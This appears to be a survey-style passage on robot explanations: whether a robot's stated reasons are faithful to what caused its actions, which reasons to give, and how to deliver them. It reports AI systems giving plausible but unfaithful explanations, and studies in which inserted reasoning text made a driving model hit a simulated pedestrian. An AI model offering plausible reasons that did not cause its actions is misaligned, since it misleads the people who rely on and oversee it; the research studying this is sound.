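In another HEXAR situation, the robot failed to bring a cup of coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR and the merged version both gave this reason, but the merged version also falsely added that the plan sent the robot to the living room without first having it fetch the coffee from the kitchen. Love, Gebellí and colleagues did not test whether people would believe the addition, but it sounds plausible, since a robot that forgets to pick up the coffee cannot deliver it. A user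 who believed it might reword the request instead of unplugging the robot.

The standard terms for this difference come from research on language software. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the system's true reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A reason given by a robot is faithful to the degree that it actually caused the robot's behaviour. The charger is a faithful and plausible reason, while the mistake in the plan is only plausible. A line copied from the navigation log might be faithful but unconvincing.

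Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, arguing that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue because a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not it is true.

With a behaviour tree, a designer can check a reason by changing a variable and running the tree again. This is harder with a neural network because nobody can read its reasoning directly. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting results.

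### Robots that write before they act

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into a robot's movements. It has no tree to search, but some of these models write out reasoning before they act. A library robot might write "A chair blocks the aisle, so I will wait", and then wait. The robot could give that sentence as its explanation, but it may have stopped for some other reason.

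Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a model with a formula. If o is what the robot observes, z the text it writes and a its action, then

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

The left side is the probability of a particular text and action, given what the robot observes. The first factor on the right is the probability that the network writes that text, and the second is the probability that it then takes that action. The second factor contains o as well as z, so the network can choose its action from the image alone and ignore what it wrote. The chair could then cause both the sentence and the stop, without the sentence affecting the stop.

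A text can match the scene, make sense and fit the action without being the reason for the action. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which merely improves performance.

To test whether the text affects the robot's action, researchers change only the text. In the library, they could replace the robot's sentence with "The aisle is free, so I will drive on". If the robot still waits, the sentence did not control it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) used an early version of this test, cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the action changed. *Do What You Say* (2025) introduced the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the result of its movements.

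Much of the later evidence comes from self-driving cars. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in a simulator and found that ORION's driving matched its text best. Inserting a text that made ORION plan to slow down shortened its predicted path over the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and a text that just repeated the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect of the original. The slowing therefore did not depend on the text's meaning, and text and driving matched because both responded to the same scene.

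Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, showed the reverse. Its driving matched its text less well, but inserting text about a pedestrian or a car made it slow down, and inserting an instruction to accelerate made it speed up. When the researchers inserted text saying the road was clear, the car hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without that text. It still braked for a stopped car that filled the lane, despite the text. Alpamayo was not trained in this simulator, so its text probably has less influence on familiar roads.

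In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that Alpamayo's text affects its driving. When they used a second model to steer Alpamayo towards more accurate reasoning in 300 difficult simulated clips, the share of clips with a collision fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

Other results for the same model are less encouraging. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four models and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They compared each effect with that of blanking out the cameras. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. For ORION and a model called AutoVLA, the average was only about 3 per cent, and deleting the text or replacing it with filler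 had a far larger effect than changing its meaning.

AutoVLA went the way it had written in 187 of the 202 scenes where it committed to left or right. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This may be partly because the researchers looked only at where the path ended, so a car that swerved around a truck and returned to its lane could count as a miss. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also reports a scene in which contradictory texts left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, though one scene cannot show how common this is. Text can clearly influence Alpamayo's driving, but a particular sentence is not necessarily the reason for a particular manoeuvre.

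A robot arm's stated reasoning can also fail to match its movements. Karnik and colleagues studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm and often writes that it is about to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and hardly moved in the rest. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the arm can still be on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. Across 100 trials, the arm completed its task 86 per cent of the time with its own reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. These differences could be due to chance, so the reasoning had no detectable benefit.

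An experiment in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this result. It used the same model on ten tasks set in one scene, so the image did not show which task the robot should do. The researchers gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong objects, then inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. Its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points but stayed 38 points below the rate with the correct instruction. In the trials by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was correct and the robot could do without the text. Written reasoning seems to matter most when nothing else tells the robot what to do. A library robot with a clear instruction and a chair in plain view may therefore write a reason that has little to do with why it stopped.

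Training may help. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for keeping its text consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action. The model then responded better to unusual changes in a scene, such as the removal of an obstacle. By their own argument, though, consistent text doesn't prove that it caused the action.

### What better delivery cannot repair

Suppose the library robot's network stopped it because of a reflection on the floor but produced the explanation that a chair was blocking the aisle. However well the robot delivered this explanation, the reader would move the chair and the robot would still not move. Every method of adapting an explanation to its listener therefore depends on the content being true.

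A robot that cannot reliably explain why it acted can still report what it detected and did. For example, it could say, "I have stopped, and there is a chair in front of me." This does not state that the chair caused the stop, but most listeners will infer that it did. It would be safer for the robot to add that it does not know why it stopped.

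## Choosing which reasons to give

A robot with access to its true reasons usually has more of them than people want to hear. Choosing which ones to mention is called content selection.

*A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2021) divides the choice into three steps. The robot first looks for causes that explain the difference between what happened and what the listener expected. It then keeps those that fit the situation and fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. If several remain, it applies a rule of thumb from psychology, such as preferring recent causes. In the paper's example, a household robot collects the washing but leaves some clothes in the basket, and its owner asks why. The owner doesn't know that the robot is washing only delicate clothes, so the robot should give that reason.

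The framework is a proposal that has not been implemented. Its second step is the hardest, because the robot has to work out what the listener is missing. Designers can prepare for this by finding out what people tend to ask and which answers people can use.

### What people want to know

Wachowiak and colleagues used films and written reports about household robots to collect questions from participants, and these questions are one guide to choosing which reasons to give. Participants rated the importance of each of their questions from 1 to 5. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories, and a second person sorted a sample of 96 again and agreed on 79 per cent.

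The most common questions, those about details of what the robot did, were not the ones people valued most. Six other categories compare as follows:

| What the question is about | Share of questions | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that might arise and how the robot would handle them | 6.1% | 4.01 |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | 3.95 |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | 3.86 |
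| What the robot can do | 12.6% | 3.64 |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| The robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | 3.53 |

The categories span only half a point, so the ranking is a weak reason to neglect any of them. People also highly valued questions about the grounds of a belief, such as "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?", so the low rank of why-questions doesn't mean that people have little interest in reasons. The library robot might therefore need to say how it detected the chair as well as that the chair was there.

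People also asked about what they had not been able to see. Details of the robot's actions made up 36 per cent of questions after the written reports and 16 per cent after the films, which already showed many of those details. The 76 participants with little experience of robots asked more about such details than the other 24 did (23.3 per cent of their questions, against 15.7 per cent) and more about the state of the surroundings (9.8 per cent, against 3.1 per cent). The more experienced participants asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. The robot may therefore need to give different facts about the same stop in the aisle, depending on who is asking and what they have seen.

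### Which reasons people find useful

A robot can answer even a clear question in several ways. For *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Cong Wang, Roberto Calandra and Verena Klös asked people to rate several answers to the same question. In one scenario, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first and opens it.

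There were six scenarios of this kind, each consisting of a short text and the same still picture of a kitchen. The 33 participants gave 120 responses in all. For each scenario they said how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation, and then rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5:

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
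| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Key contextual factors are the beliefs that led the robot to adopt its current plan. In the example, the key factor is that the dishwasher door is closed. Leaving out the key factor appears to be a much worse mistake than saying too much. Giving only the action or the goal lowered the score by almost three points, whereas adding a redundant action lowered it by about a third of a point and listing many beliefs lowered it by half a point.

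The low score for goals may not apply to everyone. The user in the dishwasher scenario has just given the robot its goal and learns nothing from hearing it again. Someone who walks into the kitchen later doesn't know the goal, and neither does the reader in the library aisle, so they may need to hear it to understand what the robot is doing.

The more surprised the participants were, the more often they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The paper describes this as "more than three times as likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If half the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, the odds are 1 to 1. At the next level the odds are 3.3 to 1, so 77 per cent want one, about one and a half times as many.

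The participants were volunteers from academic institutions, and 70 per cent were between 25 and 34. They read about robots instead of interacting with one, and they judged how useful the explanations seemed. Nobody tested whether they understood the robot better afterwards. The large gap between explanations with and without context would probably appear in a broader test too, but the smaller differences might not.

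Wang and colleagues turned their findings into an algorithm for robots that plan with beliefs and intentions. Such a robot has a library of plans, each with conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and one plan can contain another. When the robot is about to do something its user is unlikely to expect, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts from the robot's current intention and follows the chain upwards, to the intention that this one serves, then to the next, up to the top.
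2. It collects the conditions of every intention in the chain. If γ(π) stands for the conditions of intention π, the collection is Γ = γ(π₁) ∪ γ(π₂) ∪ … ∪ γ(πₙ), where π₁ is the current intention and πₙ the topmost.
3. It goes through the robot's next actions until it finds one that changes a condition in Γ.
4. It returns the conditions in Γ and the actions up to that point.

In the kitchen, the robot intends to open the dishwasher if needed, and this intention serves a larger one, to store a used cup. The algorithm finds the condition that the door is closed. Driving to the dishwasher does not change that, but opening the door does, so the search stops there. In plain English, the result is "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." (The paper's formal definition of the chain omits the current intention and could miss the closed door, but the accompanying text includes it.)

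The algorithm does not rank the conditions it collects. A robot with many layers of intentions could therefore collect a long list, including conditions the listener knows about, and give the kind of explanation that participants liked less. Wang and colleagues built the algorithm into a simulated household robot but have not yet tested its explanations on users.

### Which reasons help people fix a failure

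People may like an explanation and still not know what to do about the problem. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured whether explanations helped 70 non-experts work out what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Participants watched a simulated robot try to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away.

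Everyone first diagnosed six failures without any explanation. They then diagnosed twelve more, with each of five groups receiving a different kind of explanation. For a hidden object, the groups heard the following:

| Kind of explanation | What the robot explained |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Action | It could not find the object. |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because something hid it from view. |
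| Action and history | It had finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| Action, context and history | It had finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something hid it from view. |

Explaining the context made the clearest difference. People who heard the context improved more at identifying the fault than people who heard no explanation (p = 0.0012) or heard only about the robot's actions (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than people who heard no explanation (p = 0.007). Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

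Das and colleagues recommend combining context with history, meaning the last step that succeeded. The evidence for history is weaker. Explanations with history did better than no explanation, both for the fault (p = 0.003) and for the remedy (p = 0.006), but they report no significant advantage over explanations without it. Combining the two helped most clearly with faults inside the robot, which people cannot see by looking at the scene.

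The researchers then trained a neural network to write such explanations and tested it in a simulated office not used in training. On average, it produced exactly the right sentence 82 per cent of the time. In a second study, with 41 people, those who received the network's explanations were much better at finding the fault than those who received none. They were also better at identifying the remedy, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The network's explanations and handwritten ones did not differ significantly, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

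Saying that an object is "hidden" doesn't tell the listener what is hiding it. In a follow-up, *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021), the robot named the obstacle, as in "a credit card is underneath a newspaper". A program listed the spatial relations between objects in a camera image. Typical images contained 13 objects and about 30 relations, and when the robot recited every relation that involved the object it wanted, the real cause was hard to pick out. The researchers therefore trained a second program to compare relations two at a time, judge which better explains the failure and keep only the relevant ones. In a study with 90 participants, the resulting explanations helped people understand failures and assist the robot better than the earlier context-based explanations did.

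Both methods depend on people telling the robot in advance what matters. *Why did I fail?* (2022) points out that the first needed a handmade list of failures and their causes, and 2,100 labelled moments from simulations. The second needed human judgements about which relations are relevant. The method in *Why did I fail?* needs only a record of whether each action succeeded, which a simulation can supply automatically. It explains a failure by contrasting it with settings that would have worked.

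A test with a real robot complicates the finding that more context helps. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people worked with a robot to fill a shelf, but the robot could not handle some of the objects. At the lowest level of explanation it named the failed action, at the middle level it added the cause, and at the highest level it also mentioned the last successful step. How often people solved the problem depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. One possible reason is that the robot also made requests such as "Hand it to me" at every level, and people who know what to do may have less need to know the cause.

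People's preferences also change with the situation. In *When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), eight older adults interacted with a robot that fetched objects and explained its failures. They generally wanted short explanations, but for failures they wanted detailed ones that they could act on, and their preferences were unstable. With eight participants, this is only a first indication, but it suggests that a robot cannot give the same amount of content in every explanation.

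### Correcting the listener's picture of the robot

These studies look for the kind of content that helps most people, whereas model reconciliation computes what a particular listener needs to hear. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), the robot corrects a listener's mistaken beliefs about itself and its task, but only as many as it needs to correct to explain its plan.

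The robot's model contains the current situation, the goal and the available actions, together with what each action requires, changes and costs. Call this model M_R, the listener's picture of it M_L, and the robot's plan π*. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model:

C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R).

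It puzzles the listener because something else looks cheaper:

C(π*, M_L) > C*(M_L).

In slightly simplified notation, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections E, all of them true in M_R, such that

C(π*, M_L + E) = C*(M_L + E).

Once the listener accepts E, the robot's plan is also optimal in the listener's picture.

Suppose that the library robot plans to wait until somebody moves the chair, and that the visitor at the desk is wrong about three facts:

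- A chair blocks the aisle. The visitor thinks the aisle is free.
- The robot may not push furniture. The visitor thinks it may.
- The back aisle takes three minutes. The visitor thinks it takes two and a half.

The table shows how many minutes each plan takes, first according to the robot's model and then according to the visitor's understanding as the robot corrects it.

| Plan | Robot's model | Visitor, before any correction | Visitor, told about the chair | Visitor, told about the chair and the rule |
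|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the aisle | impossible | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| Push the chair aside and drive on | forbidden | no chair to push | 1.5 | forbidden |
| Wait for help and drive on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the back aisle | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At first the visitor expects the robot to drive straight on. After hearing about the chair, the visitor expects the robot to push it aside. The visitor expects the robot to wait only after also learning the rule. No single correction or other pair of corrections achieves this, so the smallest explanation is "A chair blocks the aisle, and I may not push furniture." The visitor is still wrong about the back aisle, but this doesn't matter because even two and a half minutes is longer than the wait. If the reader, who can see the chair, shares the visitor's other mistakes, the rule alone is enough.

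The smallest explanation can fail to account for a robot's plan once the listener learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. A person who knows neither requirement wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, and the smallest explanation is that it can't drive otherwise. If the person later learns that the body must be low too, the plan seems to lack a step for lowering it. A longer explanation avoids this by stating that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking in the arm lowers it. They call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can invalidate it.

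A program finds the smallest explanation by trying sets of corrections, smaller ones first, until the robot's plan becomes optimal. In a standard block-stacking test with ten differences between the two models, the smallest explanation needed two or three corrections, while a monotonic explanation needed three to five. In a test about transporting goods, however, the smallest explanation included four or all five of the differences, so the method does not always make explanations much shorter. The search can also be slow. On two of the block problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The researchers simulated the listeners by deleting random parts of the robot's model, so these tests measure computation and not human understanding.

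A short list of corrections can also be hard to follow, because the method assumes that the listener can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. A visitor who knows about the chair and the rule may still not see that waiting is quicker than a detour. Several explanations can also be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, so a robot needs another way to choose between them. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest expressing such preferences by penalizing some corrections more than others.

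### When the robot does not know what the listener believes

The main objection to model reconciliation is that the robot has to know the listener's model. The 2017 paper assumes this model is available in the same format as the robot's own. A library robot has no such description of its visitors. It can estimate what each of them knows, but the estimate may be wrong.

In 2018, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati proposed explanations that work for several possible listener models at once, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026). If the library robot doesn't know whether a person can see the aisle, it can mention both the chair and the rule. With this approach, some people hear things they already know.

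A different reply is to infer the mismatch from the question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do this for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. Its user might ask why it can't grasp the "greenish cup". An LLM picks out the action and the object, and then compares them with the robot's data in this order:

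1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it already do what the user asks? If so, it says that the action is possible.
3. Does it currently detect the object?
4. Does an unmet condition block the action? If not, the robot assumes that it has never learned the action.

The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation. Here, it represents the cup as a green mug but does not currently detect one. It does not need a description of everything the user believes, because the question already reveals the relevant belief.

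In tests with a simulated copy of the robot, the explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had not detected an object, and in 78.8 per cent of cases where an unmet condition blocked the action. Many errors came from unusual names in the robot's data, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent. A model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse. There were only 24 of these test cases, each run three times. Besch and colleagues have not yet studied how users respond.

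Their system also allows for the possibility that the robot is mistaken, which the original method does not. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its belief. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) argues for two-way correction in general, because neither the human nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model of the task.

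*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) considers reports for whoever takes over a task next. Nobody may know yet who that will be, so the system can neither question the person nor estimate what they know. The paper therefore tries to establish an accurate account of the state of the task instead of reconciling models. The objection holds in such cases, though a robot talking to someone face to face can often overcome it.

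If a listener says what they expected the robot to do, the robot can use that alone to choose what to explain. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find steps that the robot can hardly avoid on the way to its goal. The robot simulates wandering off at random from a step and then heading for the goal again. If it usually has to return to the same step, the step is important. It then simulates the actions the listener expected and explains the first important step that those actions would miss. If a library book were in a locked cabinet, fetching the key would be such a step. A visitor who expected the robot to drive straight to the cabinet would need to hear only about the key. The researchers tested the method in a simulated maze where the person and the robot described the situation in the same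 terms, but a library visitor and a robot may describe it differently.

### Why this path and not another?

A contrastive question gives the robot a specific alternative to examine. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question into an extra constraint on the robot's planning. If a visitor asks why the library robot doesn't take the back aisle, the planner makes a new plan that must use it. Comparing the two plans shows that the detour would take a minute longer than waiting for help. The planner doesn't need a model of the visitor's other beliefs.

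Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, apply the idea to the exact path of a robot's body and arm. They doubt that model reconciliation would work well here, because it is hard to know which of the robot's physical limits a person is unaware of. In their method, the user shows the program the path they expected, B, and asks why the robot chose path A. The program then does the following:

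1. It checks whether B breaks a constraint, for example by making the robot hit something.
2. If so, it finds the closest possible path, C, and asks whether the user means that one. Otherwise it keeps B.
3. It compares the cost of this path with the cost of A. If A is cheaper, that is the explanation.
4. If A is not cheaper, it explains that the planner would have had to start its search from a different first guess to find the other path.

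In one simulation, a robot reached for a handle from the side, but the hypothetical user had expected it to approach from the front. On the user's path, the robot would have bumped into an object behind it. The program found a similar path without the collision and explained that the robot's own path had a lower cost.

The fourth step covers plans that may not be the best available. Model reconciliation assumes that they are, but many motion planners stop at the first good solution or when their time runs out. In another simulation, a planner with ten seconds to search sent the robot round one side of a table, and the user asked why it had not gone round the other. The program ran the planner again and found that it would have needed about 30 seconds to find the user's path. The time limit was therefore the true reason for the choice, which no fact about the table would have explained.

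Explanations of failures can also name what would have to change. When a robot could not reach a water tap, the program tried dropping different combinations of constraints. It reported that the task would be possible if the speed limit were removed and the target were moved 15 centimetres, which gives an engineer two things to work on.

Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists with more than a year of experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction with each explanation was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for how well the participants' usual planners explained failures. The participants were experts rating prepared examples, so the result does not show that other people would understand the explanations. Three participants wanted to know why the planner needed longer to find the other path round the table, such as whether it led through a narrow passage. Several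 others thought some explanations suited experts and others suited lay people. An engineer can give the planner more time, but a library visitor can't, and may only need to know that the robot did not find the other path.

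## Choosing the words and the medium

Suppose the library robot has decided to explain that it stopped because a chair blocks the aisle. It can give that reason in many different sentences, or through a picture or a movement. To test whether the choice matters, researchers have to keep the reason the same and change only how the robot delivers it. This is difficult because an LLM asked to reword the reason may also change the facts, and a robot arm cannot express everything that a sentence can.

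### Templates and language models

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "I stopped because there is a THING in the PLACE." A program fills the gaps from the robot's log, using entries such as "thing: chair" and "place: aisle". Because the designer wrote the rest of the sentence, they know in advance what the robot will claim. However, somebody has to write a template for every kind of reason, and the words from the log appear unchanged in the explanation.

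In an example from Love and colleagues' simulated memory exercise, the robot ends the exercise instead of repeating a sequence of symbols. The explanation translated directly from the causal model is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This is correct, but a caregiver who doesn't know the scale learns little from it.

A designer can give an LLM the same log entries with an instruction, such as to explain the decision to a caregiver in one sentence. The LLM might write, "The user seemed very frustrated, so I ended the exercise." This is easier to understand, but "very frustrated" is the model's interpretation of the value 0.8 in the log. The wording may also differ next time, so the designer cannot check every sentence beforehand.

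LeMasurier and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2024 user study, *Templated vs. Generative: Explaining Robot Failures*. According to Love and colleagues, the generated explanations were less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones. The system they describe gives an LLM the robot's behaviour tree, its current state and any assumptions that have proved false. With that much material, the LLM chooses the facts as well as the words, so poorly chosen facts could have lowered the ratings as easily as poor wording.

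*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that comes closer to keeping the content constant. A robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal drive cases 18 times. Whenever the robot was unsure about a case, it left the case to the person, and each run was rated by how often this happened, fewer being better. A program then compared all 153 pairs of runs and wrote down the differences by fixed rules. Finally, gpt-oss:20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rewrote each text, with instructions to make it shorter and the language easier while keeping the meaning.

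In one example, the rule-written text begins by stating that Plan X "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" Plan Y. The LLM's version begins "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y." The two versions differ only in wording. Both go on to give each plan's duration, number of tasks and cost, and both classify Plan X as typical and Plan Y as atypical.

These are the averages for all pairs. The readability score depends on word and sentence length, and a higher score means an easier text.

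| Amount of detail | Words, by rule | Words, by LLM | Readability, by rule | Readability, by LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 |

At a high level of detail, the LLM removed 93 per cent of the words. Much of this was surely repetition, but the averages do not show how many facts were lost too. To check that the meaning had survived, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the two texts and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this measure counts words and ignores their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1.

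The researchers also tested what happens when a user asks for a shorter explanation. At the highest level of detail, the LLM cut its text from 121 words to 61. In the example they print, the shorter version still describes Plan X as typical but no longer mentions that Plan Y is atypical, so a request to change the wording also changed the content slightly. A program that kept a list of the facts to convey could have caught the omission.

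These results don't conflict with those from LeMasurier and colleagues. The rule-written text joined database entries with words such as "and" and "while", and handwritten templates would have been better. Nobody asked readers to judge the 2026 texts either. An LLM can tidy up clumsy text, but we don't yet know whether people understand the result better than a good template.

### Head, arm, projector and voice

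It is even harder to change the medium without changing the content. Ngo (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, had a Fetch robot pick up blocks from a table and put them into a tray. In each trial, the robot moved two blocks successfully, failed at the next one and then explained the failure. It always pointed its head at the place where it had failed. In one mode it did nothing else, and in the other three it added an arm movement, an image from a projector on the ceiling, or speech:

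| Failure | Arm | Projected image | Speech (first half of the sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block was too far away | Reached towards the block | A red arc at the limit of the arm's reach | "My arm cannot reach the block" |
| The block was too large | Tried to grasp it again | Two red lines showing how far the gripper opens | "The block is too large" |
| The block slipped out of the gripper | Tried to grasp it again | A large red X on the block | "I was unable to grasp the block" |
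| The robot detected a block that was not there | Tried to grasp it again | A red square around the empty spot | "My camera is not working" |

Every sentence ended by saying that the robot would not be able to pick the block. Each of the 24 participants saw four trials, which together covered all the failures and all the modes.

The clearest result was that speech scored higher on human likeness than the non-verbal modes. After each trial, participants rated from -3 to 3 whether a person who did the same thing should explain it in the same way. Speech scored 2.46 points higher than the head movement alone, 2.04 higher than the arm and 2.25 higher than the projection. The non-verbal modes did not differ significantly from each other.

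This is weaker evidence for speech than it seems, because people do not have projectors and rarely explain a mistake just by looking at it, so a question about human likeness favours speech. Ngo did not test whether participants understood why the robot had failed. At the end, participants did say that they wanted the robot to announce failures out loud. A few had not understood the projections and said they had seen an image but no explanation.

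The mode had no clear effect on how unexpected the robot's behaviour seemed (p = 0.09). Ngo estimated that detecting a small effect would have taken about 108 participants, so the result does not show that the modes are equally good.

The table also shows that the content changed with the medium. The robot made the same arm movement after three different failures. The projected arc showed how far the arm could reach, whereas the spoken sentence conveyed only that the block was out of reach. In the last row, the sentence was misleading because the camera had just found two real blocks. The red square was more accurate because it marked where the robot had wrongly detected a third. Someone who preferred speech to projection in that row would be choosing the less accurate explanation.

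In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues tested how well 64 participants understood a simulated robot that failed in 12 different ways. *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, a summary of the project, reports that participants identified the failure more accurately when they could ask the robot questions, with or without visual explanations, than when they had no help. But people who ask questions also choose which facts they hear, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the medium. Researchers have also compared language, maps and decision trees in simulated driving.

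### Whether a movement can replace a sentence

A movement can replace a sentence only if it leaves people with the same beliefs about why the robot acted. An arm that stretches as far as it can and stops short of a block shows that the block is out of reach, but it does not show whether the robot has given up, which the sentence in Ngo's experiment made clear.

When a robot repeats a grasp to explain itself, the movement looks exactly like a second attempt to pick up the block, so the robot needs some way to show that it is now explaining. In Ngo's study, 79 per cent of participants wanted the robot to get their attention before it explained itself, and 75 per cent thought it should do so with a sound or a louder voice.

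Other reasons have no obvious movement to express them. The library robot can drive up to the chair and back away to show that the chair is in its path, but this would look the same whether the robot isn't allowed to push furniture or is too weak to. A visitor who wants to help doesn't need to know which it is, but one who asks "Why didn't you just push it?" does. Conditions ("if somebody moved the chair"), things that are somewhere else and earlier events are also hard to show with movement.

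People who use a sign language can express rules and conditions with their hands because they and the people they sign to have learned the same language, but a library visitor has never learned what a robot's gestures mean. Borrowing a human gesture does not always help. Ngo describes an earlier online study, with 366 participants, in which a robot failed to hand over a cup because the cup was out of reach. Participants found the robot's behaviour more unexpected when it shook its head.

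A designer has to consider what people can understand without learning a code. A sentence on a screen can replace a spoken one, as Halilovic and Krivic propose for a person who did not hear the robot. An arm movement usually cannot convey the same message, because it could stand for any sentence only if the person already knew the code.

Some content is also hard to put into words. The robot could say that the block is 12 centimetres out of reach, which would be as informative as the red arc to a listener with a ruler, but without one, the arc is far more useful for moving the block within the robot's reach.

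### Contradictions between media

Since each medium has gaps, a designer may want to combine them, for example by using speech to give the reason and an image to show the place. The listener then receives several messages, which may not fit together.

In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (2024), Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues showed 74 people videos of a Pepper robot failing at three tasks. A chair blocked a light switch, a book partly covered a TV remote, and a plate was in the sink when the robot expected it on a rack. After each failure, participants watched a second video with a spoken explanation, an image marked with the objects the robot had detected, and a written list of the steps in its plan.

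Each participant saw one explanation of each of these kinds. For the television, they looked like this:

- **Coherent:** The robot says that it could not find a remote control on the table. The image shows the table with no remote control marked, and the plan stops at picking it up.
- **Dissociated:** The robot says the same, but the image shows the television and the plan continues to the step of pointing the remote control at it. Nothing in the image confirms or contradicts the sentence.
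- **Contradictory:** The robot says that it could not find the television, while the image shows that it had detected one.

Participants then answered yes, no or maybe to several questions. Their judgments of whether the information was sufficient and whether it was correct differed between the three conditions (p < 0.001 for both), though both associations were modest, at 0.28 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on whether participants thought something had gone wrong.

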